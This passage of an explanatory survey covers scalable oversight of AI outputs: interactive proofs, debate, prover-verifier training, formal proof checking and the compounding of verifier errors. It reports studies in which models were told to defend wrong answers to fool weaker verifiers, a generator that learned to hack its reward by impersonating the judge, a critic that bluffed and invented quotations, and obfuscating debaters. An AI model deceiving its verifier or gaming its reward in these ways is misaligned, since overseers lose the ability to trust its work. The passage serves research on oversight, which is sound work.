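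*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) defines the two properties that such a proof needs. The proof is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a correct output, and sound if no cheating prover has more than a small probability of convincing the verifier of an incorrect one.

A verifier with a measured false acceptance rate of 1% may still accept one particular false claim every time. If its soundness error is 1%, it rejects every false claim at least 99% of the time, including the most deceptive one a prover could construct.

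### Why fresh randomness lowers the error

Suppose a model claims that the product of two large matrices, A and B, is C. Freivalds' check tests this without repeating the multiplication. The verifier picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies B by the list, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times the same list. If C is wrong anywhere, the two answers differ for at least half of all possible lists.

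A wrong product therefore passes one check with probability at most 1/2, ten checks with probability at most 1 in 1,024, and 20 checks with probability less than one in a million. The verifier draws each list after the model has committed to C, so the model cannot tailor C to it. In general, if a false claim passes each round with probability at most q, whatever happened in earlier rounds, it passes all T rounds with probability at most qᵀ.

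*Trust but Verify* (2026) applies this formula to dialogues between language models, where its condition is much harder to meet. If an AI judge hasn't learned that a theorem requires a certain assumption, it will probably miss the omission on the tenth reading as well as the first. Its answers may vary at random, but that randomness doesn't give it a known chance of finding the error. Different judges can also have the same gap in knowledge, as the research on panels showed.

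### A dialogue with a known error limit

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, designed a procedure for a person who must decide whether to accept a model's claim but could not have produced the argument for it. It works as follows:

- The model states a claim. The claim and any records it refers to then stay fixed.
- In each round, the person chooses a check, and the model supplies the details needed to carry it out.
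- If a check fails, the person rejects the claim. If it passes, the person increases a running evidence value, which starts at 1.
- The person accepts the claim once the evidence value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest false acceptance probability they will tolerate. If they run out of rounds first, they reject it.

The value of a passed check depends on two numbers. One is q, the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly. The other is c, the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. If a botched check always passes, a false claim passes with a probability of at most:

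1 − c(1 − q)

Each passed check multiplies the evidence value by the inverse of this number. With Freivalds' check and a person who is right 99% of the time, the number is 0.505, so each pass multiplies the value by 1.98. For a δ of 5%, the value must reach 20, which takes five passed checks.

When the claim is false, the evidence value has at most a 50.5% chance of being multiplied by 1.98, and otherwise falls to zero. Because it starts at 1, never goes negative and doesn't rise on average, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds even if the model adapts its answers to everything the person has asked so far.

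Completeness is harder to maintain, because a true claim has to pass every round. If the model gives an adequate answer 99% of the time and the person checks it correctly 99% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed at least a 90% chance of passing five rounds. For 50 rounds, the guarantee drops to 37%.

Zhang and colleagues' main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organizer lists the schedule's requirements, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, then draws requirements at random and checks them. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks one, each check has a 1% chance of finding the conflict. Reaching the 5% limit then takes about 300 passed checks, even if the organizer never makes a mistake, which is three times the work of checking the whole list once. Random checks save work only when a false claim must break many requirements.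 If it must break at least a tenth of them, 29 checks are enough.

The organizer can still follow up on a suspicious answer, as long as every round has a fixed chance of a random draw. In the schedule example, drawing at random only half the time roughly halves the evidence from each passed round.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questions another and decides when to accept its answer. The simulations had no random checks and no evidence threshold, so the guarantee does not apply to them. The researchers have not tested the procedure on people, and the figures for human reliability in their examples are assumptions.

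In two stress tests, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to 198 difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond and told it to defend a wrong answer to each. The verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not know this and accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defense, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). Chance could explain the difference.

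When Sonnet was not told to deceive, it got 47 of the questions wrong at first, and Haiku accepted seven of those answers unchanged (14.9%). Haiku accepted a smaller share of the deliberate falsehoods, though 47 answers are too few to be sure of the difference. A likely reason is that Sonnet defended wrong answers to all 198 questions in the stress tests, including easy ones, whereas its own mistakes came on questions it found hard. Testing with instructed lies may therefore make a verifier look better than it is.

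### Using a second model to expose false claims

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, gives a weak verifier the help of a second strong model. Suppose one model defends a claim with a thousand-step argument, too long for the verifier to follow. The second model picks the step it rates weakest, and the two argue about that step, breaking it into smaller parts until they reach one the verifier can judge. In theory, this lets a verifier with little time settle problems far too hard for it to solve alone.

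The theory of debate depends on strong assumptions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) lists three: both models have an incentive to debate properly, they are equally capable, and one of them argues for the truth. The last assumption requires that lying be harder than refuting a lie. Formal versions also set strict conditions on who must win. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), completeness has to hold against every opponent and soundness against every cheating prover.

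A dishonest debater can win by obfuscation, splitting a false claim into many plausible parts so that the honest debater can tell something is wrong but can't find the faulty part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a version of debate in which one model breaks the claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. An honest prover can always win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that it doesn't depend very precisely on many uncertain parts. The method cannot separate true unstable arguments from false ones. A long proof in which every step is essential may well be unstable, so the method could reject some correct work.

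Recent experiments give debate some support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two statements about little-known technologies, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but did not improve when a single model argued for one answer. Even after the debate, accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

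The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. When judges of the same kind deliberated as a panel, those in a correct minority abandoned the right answer more often than those in a wrong minority adopted it, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels.

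Rhetoric can also help the wrong side in a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias in the reader. The rewritten side used jargon, fallacies or extra length, or relied on information the reader had seen first. Across 369 participants, the changes shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side accused the real culprit.

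Jargon is the closest of these to pure polish. On its own it moved verdicts by 7.2 points, but too few people saw those debates to rule out chance. The researchers also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so typical jargon may have a smaller effect.

Results are more encouraging when the judge can check the critic's objections. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, adding a critic cut false acceptances by 7.3 to 10 percentage points for three of five pairings of debater and judge, and barely changed false rejections. It made no difference for the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge summarized the critic's objections without testing them. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit.

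### Training models to argue honestly

A debate between existing models shows little about how models behave when training rewards them for winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They knew the correct answers but kept them out of the training reward.

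Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it was inserting text impersonating the judge or the critic into about 90% of its solutions, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. When a critic was trained alongside the generator, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. Debate with the critic closed about 45% of the gap between those last two figures. Accuracy also didn't collapse after the peak, which may be more valuable than the higher peak where nobody can tell when to stop training.

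The critic was prone to cheating too. In early experiments with no limit on the length of its objections, it wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem. The researchers think the players will end up fooling the judge unless something restrains them, and they capped critiques at 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge, the critic bluffed and invented quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply partly offset this.

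Prover-verifier training also trains the verifier. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves the problem and another, the translator, turns the solution into a proof that is easier to check. Half the time, the translator must instead argue convincingly for a wrong answer. The verifier learns to tell the two kinds of proof apart. If training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can improve by changing its strategy, the verifier and the faithful translator are complete and sound.

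That guarantee applies to the equilibrium, which ordinary training may never reach. A verifier that catches every deception its opponent has found so far could still miss one the opponent never tried.

### Soundness without an honest model

Chen and colleagues look for guarantees that don't depend on a debater being truthful. They treat human judgment as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect, and ask how a verifier that consults the human only a few times can check a long computation that uses thousands of these answers.

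This is impossible for some computations, because if changing a single answer could change the result, a verifier would have to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the problem to robust computations, whose result stays the same when a small share of the answers is wrong. A false result then requires many wrong answers, and spot checks can find one. If more than 5% of the answers must be wrong, 59 random checks have at least a 95% chance of including a wrong one. The rest of the method establishes that the result follows from the listed answers.

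Robustness is plausible for an overall assessment based on thousands of small judgments, and people can sometimes create it by asking several reviewers the same question. It is much less plausible for a legal contract, one of Chen and colleagues' own examples, because every passage must be correct and a single bad clause can cause harm.

Guan and colleagues reduce the work such checks require by resetting the model between questions, which is impossible with a human witness. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state before asking a different one. The model has no memory of its first answer, so it can't adjust the second to fit. In one experiment, with an image classifier standing in for human judgment, the verifier made about 76 queries to check computations that involved up to 67 million queries, with a soundness error below one in a trillion.

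The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind, so an agent with access to files or the internet would have to be isolated first. However, the method doesn't depend on cryptography, so a prover can't defeat it by solving a problem that was assumed to be hard. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage because AI is putting such assumptions under increasing scrutiny.

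### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Formal proof checkers are the strongest verifiers in everyday use. The kernel of Lean, a popular proof language, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Apart from software bugs, no generator can get an invalid proof past it, however polished the proof is. But the kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

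*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Across 13 versions and about 10,000 problems, automated checks raised 4,833 warnings and proved 398 faults mechanically, for example by finding a counterexample. These counts don't give a defect rate, because the versions overlap, many warnings are harmless, and half of the proven faults were of one kind in one collection, where statements had been entered as axioms that a prover could cite without proving them.

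Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0. A translator who forgets this can write a statement that looks right but means something else. Other statements drop a condition or make contradictory assumptions, which allow anything to be proved. An AI system called Aristotle proved a weaker version of Erdős problem 124 than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

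Faulty problem statements can also make provers look worse than they are. Two AI provers solved none of 20 problems whose statements were impossible to prove. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three of the problems and the other solved two.

Software around the kernel can also fail. In older versions of Lean, a bug let one command report success without a normal kernel check, and at least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on the bug.

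AI judges are not yet reliable enough to check the translation on their own. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to find mismatches in 92 problems with known labels, it found 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were right. In a study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, a system that translated answers into formal language and proved them was right about 84.5% of the answers it accepted.

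Even so, formal proof leaves people much less to check. They can skip a proof of thousands of lines and read only the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter. It also helps to prove some easy consequences the statement should have, and to be suspicious of a three-line proof of a famous problem.

### Testing on answers the overseer doesn't know

Most work has no formal statement to check. A strategy memo or a plan for a long experiment may also be too hard for any available expert to judge. A tester can't measure false acceptances on such work directly, but can simulate the situation with easier work.

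One approach, called sandwiching, uses tasks that experts can judge and the overseers cannot. The overseers decide whether to accept a model's work, with whatever help the method provides, and the testers use the experts' answers to measure how often the overseers were wrong. Kenton and colleagues did something similar by hiding the mathematical answers from their judge. The overseers in these tests really don't know the answers, but the tests can only include tasks whose answers the testers know.

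Applying the result to harder work assumes that the verifier still knows enough to judge the work, and that the generator doesn't make new kinds of error or behave differently when nobody can check it. Zhang and colleagues' results for Sonnet and Haiku show that the first assumption can fail badly. The two models worked on both GPQA Diamond and harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

| | GPQA Diamond | HLE |
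|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's first answers that were correct | 76% | 19% |
| Correct answers that Haiku accepted unchanged | 66.9% | 25.0% |
| Wrong answers that Haiku accepted unchanged | 14.9% | 32.1% |
| Accepted answers that were correct | 94% | 15% |

Applying Haiku's acceptance rates from GPQA to the lower base rate on HLE would have predicted that 51% of accepted answers were correct. The actual figure was 15%, slightly lower than if Haiku had accepted every answer. *Trust but Verify* attributes the drop to the verifier lacking the knowledge to check the answers.

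Checking worked better with a stronger pair of models. When GPT-5.5 answered the HLE questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the answers, 42% of the first answers and 59% of the accepted ones were correct. Extrapolation may therefore sometimes work, but a developer could not have predicted from the GPQA results alone which outcome to expect.

A developer can test the extrapolation by sorting checkable tasks by difficulty, measuring both acceptance rates on all but the hardest group, and writing down a prediction for that group before testing it. If the prediction fails, there is no basis for extrapolating further. A correct prediction shows that the method worked for one step, but a much longer step would still need to be justified. The general trend is unfavorable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues tested four oversight games,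 and that oversight succeeded less often in all of them as the overseen system became stronger.

### How small error rates add up

Long projects need much lower error rates than single answers do. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the arithmetic for work that is correct only if every step is correct. If errors are independent, the chance that all steps succeed is the product of their individual chances, so it shrinks with each added step.

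Suppose a verifier accepts 0.1% of wrong steps, and a project produces 1,000 wrong steps. By the same formula as for repeated forensic comparisons, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 10,000 wrong steps, the chance is over 99.9%.

Only wrong steps add to the risk of false acceptance. If a generator gets 99% of 1,000 steps right, ten are wrong, and the risk is about 1%. Making the generator more accurate therefore reduces the risk as effectively as improving the verifier, provided the remaining errors are no harder to catch.

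To keep the risk near 1% with 1,000 wrong steps, the false acceptance rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 300,000 independent wrong outputs with no false acceptances. Few developers could collect and label that many.

Shared causes change the pattern of failures. In the extreme case, the verifier has a 0.1% chance of accepting all 1,000 wrong steps and otherwise catches every one. The expected number of false acceptances is still one, but a rare mass failure replaces frequent single errors. Which is worse depends on the work. One wrong step invalidates a proof, whereas a survey of 10,000 documents might still be useful with a few scattered mistakes but worthless if the mistakes all favor the same conclusion.

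### Whether measured verifiers can support a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one in 2025 in which debate training helps make an AI system honest. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarizes it, the argument depends on a reward signal that developers can trust and on assumptions about whether training converges, how widely it explores and whether debaters can obfuscate.

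One reason for optimism is that a safety argument doesn't need a perfect verifier. If the system's work tolerates occasional errors, a low measured error rate may be enough, and robust computations are a way to design such work. Debate also uses the strong model's abilities, so the checking may improve as the generator does. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a judge weaker than the generator it supervised stayed useful through most of a training process that quickly corrupted the same judge when it worked alone. They add that in practice each generation of models may judge the next, which would keep the gap in ability small.

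One reason to doubt this is that tests with known answers leave out errors nobody recognizes, which are the errors a safety argument most needs to cover. Training and selection also push generators towards errors the verifier misses. *Checking the Checkers* warns that audits on fixed outputs may understate how often a generator in training finds errors it can exploit, although nobody has yet measured this directly. The HLE results show that a verifier's judgment can be useful on one question set and worthless on the next. Honesty is also only part of safety. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that models can follow the rules of a debate honestly and still disclose information they shouldn't through the transcript.

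Much of the disagreement depends on how bad a single accepted error would be. The optimists have the better argument when errors are recoverable and people later discover many of them, because measured false-acceptance rates can then support a decision to deploy and be corrected as new results come in. When one accepted error could be catastrophic, the skeptics' argument is stronger, since sampling can't establish a low enough rate and the test can't include the errors of most concern. A developer in that position needs soundness or a formal proof for the critical step, or a design in which that step doesn't depend on the verifier.

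### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The verifier accepts under 1% of this generator's wrong outputs on this kind of task | A blind test on the generator's own errors, large enough to put the upper bound below 1% |
| No strategy can get a false claim accepted more than 5% of the time | A proof that the checks catch every false claim with a known probability, and evidence that whoever performs them does so correctly |
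| A critic makes the judge more reliable | Both acceptance rates on the same outputs with and without the critic, measured again after any training |
| This theorem is true | A proof that the kernel accepts, a list of the axioms it uses, and an expert's confirmation that the formal statement has the intended meaning |
| A long project contains no accepted error | Limits on the number of wrong steps and on the false acceptance rate per step, or an independent check of the final result |
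| The verifier will work on somewhat harder tasks | Results at several levels of difficulty, including a successful prediction for the hardest level that people can check |
| The verifier is reliable on work that nobody can check | A soundness guarantee that covers the work, since no test can measure the rate directly |
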